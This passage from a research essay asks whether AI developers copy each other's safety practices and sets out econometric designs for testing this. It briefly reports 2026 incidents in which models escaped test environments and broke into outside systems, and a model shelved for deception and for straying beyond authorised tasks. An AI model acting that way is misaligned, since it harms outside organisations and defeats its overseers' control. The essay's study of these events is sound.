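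Similar capabilities explain the dates well. As METR notes, OpenAI had already warned in February that models like deep research were close to helping novices create biological threats. By then, all three companies had written thresholds at roughly that point. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined its "High" level as helping anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Google's threshold was significant help for a non-expert, and Anthropic's was significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Three companies with similar thresholds and similar models should add safeguards at similar times, even if none of them watches the others.

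The closeness of the dates is therefore weak evidence that stricter practice spread between the companies. If each company crossed its threshold at a random time in the same six months, independently of the others, the chance that all three dates would fall within 71 days is about 34%. For a one-year period, the chance is about 10%.

The companies may have been influenced earlier, when they wrote their thresholds. If OpenAI or Google drew on work by Anthropic or METR in 2023 and 2024, the 2025 activations were partly a delayed effect. A study of reactions only in the weeks after 22 May would miss this earlier influence.

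Capability also cannot explain why both companies acted without proof of danger. Anthropic had applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Eight weeks later OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI could have waited for that evidence. Anthropic's public example may have made caution easier to defend inside OpenAI, although OpenAI's own tests and its February warning also gave it reasons for caution. Internal records of OpenAI's decision would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the dates.

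### Admitting to accidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

| Date of disclosure | Developer | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic | Models had entered outside systems in four incidents |
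| By 10 August | Meta | A model had entered an outside company's systems |
| September | Google | Gemini had entered the systems of three companies |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Models had taken unintended actions on real websites, during tests and internal use |

The dates for Anthropic's four incidents come from its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and Google's case comes from the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

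OpenAI's disclosure gave its rivals two reasons to come forward. It gave them cause to search their own test records, and it made admitting an accident less damaging, since no rival would be the only company to have had one. That would be a case of openness spreading between developers. But outsiders were also prompting reviews. Hugging Face was a victim with its own reasons to speak, and METR independently investigated OpenAI's agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its own cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester with such a list can push both companies to disclose, even if neither influences the other. On 2 August, the European Commission also gained the power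 to enforce its AI rules, and the EU's code of practice covers serious incidents.

To separate these explanations, researchers need the date of each accident as well as the date of its disclosure. If a company disclosed an August accident in September, it may just be reporting a new accident. A spring accident disclosed only after OpenAI's announcement is more informative, because something led the company to look for past accidents or to disclose one it already knew about.

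If a norm of openness was spreading, it was still weak, since even the company that disclosed first did not do so consistently. In early September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

Testing rules changed too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some frontier training while the company improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new requirements. It also began requiring GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends, before staff can use them. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our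 evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Both companies reduced their models' contact with the outside world, but each had just had accidents that gave it reason to do so without the other's example. The evidence of spread would be much stronger if a developer adopted the same rules without having had an accident of its own.

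OpenAI's new rule on evaluation before internal use might eventually provide a documented case. Anthropic has promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, and this promise would apply if Anthropic judged OpenAI's evaluation to be better than its own equivalent. If Anthropic then gave OpenAI's rule as the reason for a change in a Risk Report, that would be direct evidence of a positive β in the stricter direction. GovAI welcomed the promise because it supports a race to the top, and urged other companies to copy it.

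### Did anyone follow OpenAI's restraint?

The safeguards and disclosures above cost the companies relatively little. Holding back a model costs more because rivals can win customers in the meantime. OpenAI held back a model twice in two months.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was slowing the release of its upcoming Astra model to allow more testing because it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, its closest rival, publicly declined to do something similar. It said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work. GPT-6 Astra reached its first outside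 customers on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause, so its answer does not necessarily mean that it ignored OpenAI. The frontier companies also signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but because they signed it together, it cannot show whether one company followed another.

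The second case was stronger. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

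This event is useful for measuring influence because its cause was specific to one company. A new law affects every developer, but a failed test of GPT-6.1 Astra gave Meta and Google no direct reason to change their plans. In the two-firm model, the failed test is a push on firm 1 alone. If β were positive and large, close rivals should have become more cautious in the following weeks. They could also have seen a chance to get ahead and sped up.

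No public response is a clear case of stricter practice spreading. The nearest candidate is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November, 63 days later, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. By then OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic would have been following a restraint that had ended. Anthropic had also said on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is a more direct reason to pause. The White House accord, signed one day after the report about GPT-6.1, also makes any smaller change that autumn hard to interpret.

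OpenAI's restraint may also have been too brief to prompt a response from rivals. Its customers waited only a month or two for the successor, and rivals with releases already scheduled had little time to reconsider. A rival might also have added a week of testing without telling anyone. OpenAI had its own reasons to hold back, too. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios in August that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause.

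Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards. Like the hope Anthropic expressed in 2023, this shows that a developer wants its restraint to spread.

### Strengthening is easier to see

Companies usually want the public to know that they have become stricter, so the public evidence of stricter practice is more complete and better dated than the evidence of weaker practice. For example, OpenAI's safety chief explained the shelving of GPT-6.1 on the record, while the 2025 reports that OpenAI had shortened its tests relied on anonymous sources.

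Developers show the same bias when they explain revisions of their frameworks. On Zhu's strict definition, their explanations omit 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, so someone who read only those explanations would have found 57 of 187 weakenings and 26 of 54 strengthenings. Weakenings make up 78% of the actual changes in this group, but only 69% of the changes that reader would find. If a developer weakened 100 commitments and strengthened 100, then at the same rates the reader would find about 30 weakenings and 48 strengthenings, and the framework would seem to be getting stricter. A rival that compares the full texts, however, can find every change.

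This bias affects the companies as well as the people studying them. Suppose a rival learns of changes only from these accounts and responds by half a unit to each unit of strengthening or weakening it notices. Its average response would be 0.24 units to a strengthening (0.5 × 0.48) and 0.15 to a weakening (0.5 × 0.30). Stricter practice would spread more than laxer practice, even though the rival responds equally to the changes it notices.

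Companies' statements about their own influence are biased in the same direction. Anthropic has written publicly that its framework encouraged others to adopt similar ones, and it had a strong incentive to say this. No developer has a comparable incentive to announce that its example made rivals laxer.

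## Which research designs could separate influence from common causes?

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their biological safeguards within 71 days of one another, but the similarity of their models explains the timing as well as influence does. More dates like these would not separate the two explanations, so researchers need a comparison for which they imply different results, such as one between rivals that a change should affect strongly and rivals it should barely affect. Economists and political scientists have made such comparisons for other industries and for governments. In their review of methods, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin list random assignment of peers and random shocks among the main approaches. Nobody can randomly assign rivals to AI companies, but some shocks affect one company for reasons largely unrelated to the others.

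### Regressions that always find something

Collecting testing times for many months and regressing each company's time on the industry average would not separate influence from common causes. *The perils of peer effects* (Angrist, 2014) shows that such a regression gives a coefficient of exactly 1 however the companies behave, because the average is calculated from the same companies' times. Leaving each company out of its own average avoids this problem, but the coefficient then measures only how alike the members of a group are.

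Researchers usually remove common shocks by comparing companies within the same month. With five companies and a simple average of rivals, this comparison cannot show whether companies influence each other. Suppose one company tests for 4 days longer than the average of all five. The other four must then fall short of that average by a total of 4 days, or an average of 1 day each. The same ratio holds for every company in every month, so regressing each company's testing time on its rivals' average gives a coefficient of −4 whether or not there is any influence. *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, by Caeyers and Fafchamps, analyses a general form of this problem, which biases estimates of peer effects downwards. A study of frontier developers can avoid this result only if it gives some rivals more weight than others.

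Angrist also reanalyses a study of 1,579 first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigns roommates largely at random. Students who drank beer in high school were about 10 percentage points more likely to join a fraternity or sorority. When the original researchers compared group averages instead of individuals, the figure was 10 points for rooms, 15 for floors and 23 for dormitories. They concluded that social influence multiplies individual differences in large groups, by about 2.2 times in a dormitory. But the standard error of the dormitory estimate was 19 points, and Angrist attributes the rising numbers to how the method behaves when there are few groups and they are nearly identical.

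Angrist finds studies most convincing when something changes a person's peers without changing the person, and notes that these studies have mostly found little peer influence. Most of his examples concern students and neighbours. Companies watch their competitors closely, so they may well respond to peers more than individuals do, but a large estimate from a weak design would not be good evidence of this.

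### Comparing close rivals with distant ones

If developer A cuts its testing, contagion should make close competitors cut theirs by more than distant ones, which a common shock that hits everyone equally would not. An event study with exposure tests this:

s_it = α_i + τ_t + β·w_iA·C_At + e_it

- s_it is developer i's safety practice at time t, in days of testing for instance.
- α_i covers lasting differences between developers, and τ_t covers whatever moves all of them at time t.
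- w_iA is i's exposure to A, from 0 to 1, fixed before the event.
- C_At is the change in A's practice, which is zero before the event.
- e_it is everything else.

Suppose A cuts its testing by 10 days. A close rival with an exposure of 0.8 goes from 20 days to 15, and a distant one with an exposure of 0.2 goes from 20 to 18. The close rival cut 3 more days and its exposure was 0.6 higher, so β would have to be 3/(0.6 × 10) = 0.5. A's influence then accounts for 4 of the 5 days the close rival cut and 1 of the 2 days the distant rival cut. The remaining day in each case came from something that affected both rivals.

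This difference-in-differences comparison is valid only if close and distant rivals would have changed by the same amount if A had done nothing. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI because the companies that compete most closely also have the most similar models, so they tend to reach a dangerous capability in the same months. A measure of exposure based on model strength would therefore pick up common shocks as well as competition.

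Customers offer a better measure:

w_ij = (spending at i by customers who also pay j) ÷ (all spending at i)

If 100 customers pay A, 20 pay B and 15 pay both, and everyone spends the same, B's exposure to A is 0.75 and A's exposure to B is 0.15. Some of the data needed to calculate this exist. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses daily records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and follow individual anonymous accounts, 70% of which used at least two providers. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, software developers are probably overrepresented among its users, and researchers need a licence for the detailed data. Its users presumably also find switching easy, so the records may exaggerate every overlap, though they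 could still rank the pairs correctly.

Researchers could instead compare how companies describe their products, as others have done with American firms' annual reports. Staff moves would suit a study of learning better than one of commercial pressure. Whichever measure they choose, researchers should include similarity in model strength as a separate term, so that they don't mistake the effect of a shared capability jump for the effect of exposure through customers.

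Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, shows how hard it is to find a comparison group that an event in AI leaves untouched. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of them with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. He ended a more natural comparison, with other non-Chinese firms, in May because their disclosures also rose and because Anthropic extended access in June to about 150 more organisations without naming them. Anthropic had also chosen the original group for its importance, not at random. The study measures the effect of model access, not contagion, but a study of contagion would face the same difficulty because every developer reads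 the news about its rivals. If researchers put the distant rival's exposure at 0.2 when it is really 0.5, they would estimate a β of only 0.25 when the true value is 0.5.

### What American states did

Political scientists have used exposure for years to ask whether US states relax environmental rules to attract business. Instead of one event, they follow every state's enforcement over time:

E_it = δ·Σ_j w_ij·E_jt + b·x_it + α_i + τ_t + e_it

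Here E_it is state i's enforcement in year t, the sum is the weighted average of its competitors' enforcement, and x_it stands for other influences such as unemployment or the governor's party. The coefficient δ corresponds to β. Because states affect each other, researchers first predict competitors' enforcement from those competitors' income, population and similar traits, then use the prediction in place of actual enforcement. This works only if competitors' traits affect a state's enforcement solely through the competitors' enforcement.

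Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, applied this to inspections and penalties under three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. States clearly responded to their economic competitors, but they followed them towards stricter enforcement about as readily as towards laxer enforcement. This is contagion in both directions rather than a race to the bottom. Earlier studies had disagreed. One study of industry spending on pollution control found that states reacted only to stricter neighbours, while a study of mine safety found that they reacted only to laxer ones.

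A companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007), tested whether vulnerable states responded more. It estimated separate coefficients for states with smaller, slower-growing, more mobile or more polluting economies. Only the size of the economy made a noticeable difference, and the difference was modest. In several comparisons, the only states that responded were those expected to feel the least pressure. The assumption that a struggling AI developer is the most easily influenced also needs testing.

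*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and did find the lopsided response that a race to the bottom implies. For mining, the response was stronger under Republican presidents. Even with 48 states and decades of records, the direction of influence depended on the law and the period. A single β for all safety practices at all AI companies would probably hide similar differences, so researchers should estimate weakening and strengthening separately.

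### A push that hits one firm

The second design looks for an event that changes A's practice but gives its rivals no reason of their own to change. Let z be the event, π its effect on A's practice and ρ the change that follows at a rival. Then

β = ρ/π

If a lawsuit leads A to add 10 days of testing and a rival then adds 3, β is 3/10, or 0.3. The two firms will keep responding to each other, but in the two-firm model this multiplies both changes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

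This design requires that the event affect the rival only through A. Lawyers at every other company can learn from a lawsuit against A what courts might punish. If the rival would have added 2 of its 3 days for that reason alone, the true β is 0.1. Losing key safety staff raises a similar problem if they join the rival, though less so if they join a university. A failed internal test is less likely to affect the rival directly, but OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not a very useful case because the White House accord followed too soon afterward.

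Leary and Roberts (2014), in *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, considered using events like these to study corporate borrowing but rejected them because they are too rare and seldom affect only one company directly. Even a chief executive's accidental death affects rivals, because it changes the market for chief executives. They used share prices instead, because a company whose shares do unexpectedly well tends to rely less on debt. They took the part of each company's return that neither the market nor its industry could explain and tested whether its competitors' debt changed a year later. Removing the shared part reduced the correlation between a company's return and its industry's from 0.37 to 0.02.

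Their data contained 80,279 yearly observations of 9,126 US companies from 1965 to 2008. When competitors' debt relative to assets rose by one standard deviation, a company's own rose by about 10%, a larger effect than that of any other factor they measured. Smaller and less profitable companies followed the leaders, but not the other way around. Companies also responded to a competitor's share-price surprise only when the competitor had changed its borrowing, which suggests that they were copying the borrowing and not reacting to the surprise itself. *When Do Peers Matter?*, by Kostova and co-authors, used the same method in 47 countries and also found that companies follow their peers.

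The method doesn't transfer easily to AI. It needs at least two years of monthly share prices for each company, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't have, and most unexpected moves in the share prices of Alphabet and Meta have to do with advertising. Leary and Roberts also had 217 industries to compare.

Close votes provide a push that is nearer to random. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, studied shareholder proposals on matters such as emissions and workforce diversity. A proposal that wins 50.1% of the vote passes and one that wins 49.9% fails, though the companies concerned are probably much alike. The formula compares rivals on either side of the line:

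s_i,after = a + b·(v − 50%) + ρ·Pass + e_i

Here v is the share of votes in favour, and Pass is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed. In an earlier draft by Cao and colleagues, the product-market rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed scored 0.16 points higher on social responsibility the next year than the rivals of companies where one narrowly failed. This is a sizeable effect, given that the standard deviation of the scores was 0.42.

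The draft had 38,630 observations of rivals but only 135 close votes, meaning those within about 16 percentage points of the passing threshold. A proposal with 35% support did not fail by luck, so the design relies on the straight-line adjustment for vote share as well as on chance. The result also held within half that range.

Cao and colleagues interpreted the result differently in the draft and the published article. In the draft, they reported that rivals' share prices fell when a proposal passed, and suggested that competitors were copying without much thought. In the published version, they called the copying a strategic response to a competitive threat. A design can show that one firm influenced another without showing why.

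A few cutoffs determine how AI models are treated, such as the one set by the classified hacking test in President Trump's order of June 2026. A model just above the cutoff faces government testing and a possible delay, while a nearly identical model just below it does not. Researchers with access to the scores could compare how rival developers behaved after a model fell just above the cutoff with how they behaved after one fell just below. But the scores are secret, few models will fall near the cutoff, and a developer that knows the cutoff may adjust its model to stay under it.

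### Does a rival's move make the next one likelier?

Many safety practices are either present or absent. A developer has a competitor clause or it doesn't. For these, researchers can use a hazard model, which extends the earlier formula for late system cards to the adoption of any practice and adds exposure:

h_i(t) = h₀(t)·exp(θ·Σ_j w_ij·a_j(t) + b·x_i(t))

- h₀(t) is the chance common to all developers in month t, including the effect of any law.
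- a_j(t) is 1 if rival j adopted the practice before month t, and w_ij is i's exposure to j.
- x_i(t) stands for i's own traits, such as the strength of its latest model.
- θ is positive if adoption by rivals makes adoption more likely.

Suppose the common chance of adopting a practice is 2% a month and exp(θ) is 2. Once rivals with a combined exposure of 0.75 have adopted the practice, a developer's monthly chance rises to 2% × 2^0.75, or about 3.4%. Its chance of adopting within a year rises from 22% to 34%. A second model with its own θ would cover developers that drop a practice.

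The hazard model assumes that, after controlling for the month and each developer's traits, only influence makes close rivals adopt practices at similar times. Similar companies often act at similar times, so if the list of traits omits a relevant one, the estimate of influence could include its effect.

Davis (1991), in *Agents Without Principles*, made this kind of comparison for the "poison pill", a defence that makes a company extremely expensive to buy against its board's wishes. The pill spread rapidly among Fortune 500 companies between July 1984 and August 1989. Davis attributed this partly to ownership and other traits of each company, and partly to companies sharing directors with earlier adopters. Chu and Davis (2016) found that such ties no longer explained how new practices spread. A measure of exposure can therefore stop working over time, and in AI this may happen within a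 year or two.

Hazard models can also be used to study the spread of laxer rules. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied when US states adopted laws that forbid their agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and found that competition between states for business helped these laws spread. These laws resemble the competitor clauses in AI frameworks because both limit how far a government or company will go beyond others.

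Of the four designs, this one has the best AI data. Dated frameworks show when each developer adopted a competitor clause, added a numerical threshold or weakened its pledge to pause. Restricted releases, such as Mythos Preview's, also have public dates. But researchers also need to know that a developer did not have a practice in a given month, which is harder to establish because a company that never mentions outside testing may still do it.

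### Looking inside the decision

Process tracing starts from one decision and looks for evidence of how people made it. Political scientists use it where cases are too few for statistics. It compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if the rival's move had influenced the decision with how likely it would be otherwise:

odds of contagion after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if contagion) ÷ P(evidence if not)

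Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a company shortened its tests because a rival had. An executive then tells a newspaper that competition forced the change. If executives would say this in 60% of cases where it was true and 40% where it wasn't, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. An internal memo from the week of the decision that gives the rival's shorter tests as the reason would be stronger evidence. If such a memo would turn up in 40% of true cases and 5% of false ones, it would raise even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. These percentages are invented, but writing down such estimates before opening the files stops a researcher from treating every document as confirmation.

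The most useful document would be a launch schedule with its earlier versions. If the schedule allowed 30 days of testing on Monday, the developer learned of a rival's lighter tests on Tuesday, and the schedule allowed only 15 days by Friday, the order of events would be clear even if public dates later suggested that the rival acted second. Developers hold these records, and outsiders see them mainly through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries. Anthropic's Risk Reports may eventually provide a public version.

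The main danger is that the available documents are a selective sample. Leaked memos come from people with a complaint, and a company under investigation has reasons to word its memos carefully. Researchers should also examine decisions where a rival had changed its practices and the company did nothing. Otherwise, they will only see cases where the company responded.

Survey answers and statistical estimates can disagree. Leary and Roberts cite a survey in which almost a quarter of finance chiefs called competitors' behaviour an important input to their borrowing decisions, but in Leary and Roberts's own estimates it was the strongest influence. The other finance chiefs may not have noticed how much they copied, or may not have wanted to admit it. Konisky asked senior state environmental officials about the pressures behind his statistical results, and almost half believed that enforcement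 was an important factor in where companies built new plants. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, which uses a survey of state environmental managers, likewise reports that regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. Answers like these show that a motive existed, but not that any particular inspector skipped an inspection because of it.

### Checks for false results

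Any of these designs can produce a spurious effect, so in a good study, researchers also test for the effect in cases where there should be none.

One design checks outcomes that one firm's influence on another should not change. In Leary and Roberts's data, the share-price surprises that moved competitors' borrowing had no effect on their investment, research spending or dividends. If the surprises had reflected good prospects for the whole industry, investment should have moved too. Similarly, if one AI developer weakens its biological tests, its rivals' rules on how long they keep customers' data should stay the same. If those rules loosen as well, a broader cause is affecting the rivals.

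Researchers can also use false events and false rivals to test for effects where none should appear. Cao and colleagues pretended that proposals needed 35%, 45%, 55% or 65% of the vote to pass, and found no jump at any of these thresholds. They also found no effect on companies that didn't compete with the voting company.

In one version of their study, Leary and Roberts used share-price surprises at competitors' customers in other industries. As a check, they replaced each customer with a randomly chosen company from the same industry that had no link to the competitors, and repeated this 100 times. The effect of these false customers was typically close to zero, as it should be. But in the regressions on the level of debt, at least a quarter of the false effects passed the usual test of statistical significance, when only about 5% should have. Comparing the true effect with the false ones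 is therefore more trustworthy than the usual test, and the true customers still produced a stronger effect, in the expected direction, than about 95% of the false customers did.

A study of AI developers can copy it by moving each event to many random dates and calculating

p = (1 + number of false dates with an effect at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of false dates)

If 9 of 199 false dates give an effect at least as large as the real one, then p, counting the real date, is 10/200, or 5%. The false dates should keep the real spacing between releases and avoid the real events.

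The remaining check is whether close rivals were already diverging from distant ones before the event. To test this, researchers replace the single β with one for each month before and after the event. If the gap was already opening, the event didn't start it. In AI, a gap that opens a few weeks before the event might reflect anticipation, but one that opens a year before almost certainly has another cause.

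### A study to register in advance

Researchers could combine these pieces into one study and publish the plan before collecting the results. They would need new events, because people formed their ideas about contagion from the events of 2023 to 2026, and researchers can't test those ideas on the same events. The earlier events are still useful for practice. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 could serve as the first new event if researchers published the plan before Anthropic's rivals revised their frameworks.

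The study would follow eight practices at each developer: the pledge to pause, competitor clauses, biological safeguards, outside testing before release, same-day system cards, isolation of tests, evaluation before internal use, and disclosure of incidents. After each event, coders would score every practice at every other developer as weaker (−1), unchanged (0) or stricter (+1). The main equation is

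y_iek = α_ie + λ_ek + β·w_iA·m_ek·d_e + e_iek

- y_iek is the score of developer i on practice k after event e.
- α_ie covers anything that moved all of i's practices at that time, such as an investor's deadline.
- λ_ek covers anything that moved practice k at every developer, such as a law or new evidence that a test doesn't work.
- m_ek is 1 for the practice that A changed and 0 for the other seven.
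- d_e is +1 if A became stricter and −1 if it became laxer.

Suppose A weakens its pledge to pause, and the average scores over many events of this kind look like this:

| Rivals | Practice A changed | Other practices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close (exposure 0.8) | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Distant (exposure 0.2) | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

All the developers became laxer, and all of them weakened the practice in question more than their other practices. Neither fact is evidence of contagion. The close rivals' extra weakening of that practice is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3, and dividing this by the difference in exposure gives a β of 0.5.

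| Part of the plan | Specification |
|---|---|
| Developers | The five frontier developers, plus the others with published frameworks as more distant rivals |
| Events | Any change by one frontier developer in one of the eight practices, over two years from registration, that two coders independently judge important |
| Exposure | Share of spending by customers who also pay the developer that changed, from the six months before the event |
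| Time window | The rival's next framework revision within 12 months, or its next comparable model within 120 days |
| Second term | Similarity of model strength, in place of customer exposure, to catch shared capability jumps |
| Separate estimates | One β for weakening and one for strengthening |
| Checks | 199 sets of false dates; scores for the same practices in the six months before each event |
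| Counts for contagion | The 95% interval for β lies above zero, and the result survives the second term and both checks |
| Counts against | The 95% interval lies entirely below 0.2 |

In the two-firm model, a β of 0.2 makes the total loss from one firm's cut 25% larger, and a smaller β would matter much less to policy. With so few developers, the interval may well include both zero and 0.2, which would leave the question open. Researchers should state in the plan beforehand that such a result would be inconclusive, or the press will report it as a failure to find contagion.

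This study would miss influence that reaches every developer equally. If one company's late system card made late publication seem normal across the industry, λ_ek would absorb the effect and β would be zero. Process tracing could still detect it. For every event, including those that no rival followed, the researchers should ask each rival when it learned of the change and whether the news affected a decision.

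Existing data cover the outcomes unevenly. Zhu's coding of framework revisions runs to July 2026 and includes most of the written commitments. System cards have public dates, and Epoch AI's table gives release dates and model strength. Chen's list gives some testing windows, but hardly any for Google, Meta or xAI. Measuring exposure would require obtaining the OpenRouter records or, better, a sample of business customers' bills. Nobody outside the companies knows when managers set a testing schedule or when they heard what a rival was planning.

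## How much can a handful of firms prove?

A study like the one just described would score eight practices at eleven other developers for each event, giving 88 scores per event and 880 for ten events. But those scores would come from only twelve companies and ten events, and scores from the same company or event tend to be similar. The strength of the study's evidence therefore depends much more on the number of companies and independent events than on the number of scores.

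### Clusters

A cluster is a group of observations that share causes. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, the same people changed dozens of commitments at the same time and for related reasons, so those changes form a cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for how much this matters. If each cluster has M observations, and any two in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary formula understates the variance of an average by a factor of

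1 + (M − 1)·ρ

Zhu's data contain 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve framework revisions, or about 25 per revision. Zhu's totals imply a correlation of about 0.15 between the directions of two changes in the same revision. This correlation reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so the 306 changes carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, each revision would count as a single observation.

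The formula assumes clusters of equal size, but Zhu's range from 1 change to 60. Calculating the standard error directly from the totals avoids that assumption. It gives these results for the 75% of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment:

| What counts as independent | Number | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | 306 | 2.5 points | 70 to 80% |
| Each revision | 12 | 5.7 points | 63 to 88% |
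| Each developer | 7 | 7.0 points | 58 to 92% |

The finding that most changes were weakenings holds even in the last row. A comparison between two groups of developers would have a much smaller margin for error.

A margin of error makes sense even when the data include every public revision. Studying contagion means estimating what developers would have done in other circumstances, and the revisions they made are only one of many possible sets of decisions.

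Events create clusters too. If five developers start publishing system cards on time because of California's SB 53, all five changes come from one event. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering, which allows for resemblance within a company and within an event, but it needs many of both.

### Why the usual correction fails

Researchers normally correct for clustering by estimating the error from the differences between clusters. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that 42 clusters are enough, or perhaps 20 if they are all the same size. There are five frontier developers, and only twelve companies have published frameworks.

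The number of companies an event affects matters even more than the total. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons between a few affected units and 100 unaffected ones when the true effect was zero. A standard test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one affected unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. With one affected unit, the calculation fits that unit's result perfectly, so there is no error left to show how much the result normally varies.

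Mosk faced a mild version of this problem with the 13 companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. As a check, he estimated the effect for each company separately and found that the average of the 13 estimates clearly differed from zero (p = 0.002). With only three close rivals, the average would have to be at least 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2 times in a large sample.

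### Counting every possible arrangement

An exact permutation test avoids this approximation. Suppose developer A cuts its testing. Three close rivals then cut theirs by 9, 7 and 6 days, while five distant rivals change theirs by −5, −3, −2, 0 and +1 days. If exposure to A made no difference, any three of the eight companies could equally well have been the close rivals. The number of ways to choose three companies from eight is

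8! ÷ (3! × 5!) = 56

The three actual close rivals cut a total of 22 days, and no other group of three firms gives a total that large. The p-value is therefore 1/56, or 0.018. Testing also for close rivals becoming stricter could double this to 0.036.

This is the best possible result with groups of this size, but it is fragile. If the distant rival that cut 5 days had cut 8, three of the 56 choices would give a total of at least 22 days, and p would rise to 3/56, or 0.054.

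| Rivals | Highly exposed | Possible choices | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 3 | 165 | 0.006 |

When one of the five frontier developers changes a practice, four rivals remain, so a single event can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however strongly they respond. Perfect results in two independent events, each with two of the four rivals highly exposed, would give 1/36, or about 0.028. But if the same two companies are highly exposed both times, and they generally change their practices more than the others do, the second event adds little new evidence.

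The test therefore assumes that, without contagion, close and distant rivals would vary by similar amounts. Alvarez and colleagues point out that such tests produce too many false positives when the affected unit is naturally more volatile than the rest. A company that often revises its policies will show larger changes after any event, even one it ignored.

### Testing many practices and time windows

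Suppose a researcher tests eight practices over four time windows, which makes 32 tests. If the tests are independent and there is no contagion, the chance that at least one of them gives a perfect result is

1 − (55/56)^32 = 44%

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 32 tests, each one would need a p-value below 0.0016, but the smallest possible value is 0.018. Even with three tests, the threshold is 0.017, still slightly below that minimum. The tests overlap, since a response within 30 days is also a response within 90, so the 44% is somewhat too high and the correction somewhat too strict. Even so, a study of eight rivals can support one main test, and the researchers have to choose it before they see the results.

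### Evidence from repeated episodes

Researchers can combine weak evidence from many events using a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed outcomes are under two hypotheses. Suppose a close rival follows a developer's change within 90 days in 60% of cases if there is contagion and in 40% if there isn't. Each time the rival follows, the ratio in favor of contagion is multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each time it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

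Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add. If contagion is real, the average gain per episode is

0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.67) = 0.2 × ln(1.5) = 0.081

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln(20), or 3.00. Each episode adds 0.081 on average, so the expected total reaches 3.00 after about 37 episodes. The chance of having reached 20 to 1 after exactly 37 episodes is slightly below one half. A researcher who continues until the ratio passes 20 needs eight more episodes in which the rival followed than in which it didn't, which takes 40 episodes on average.

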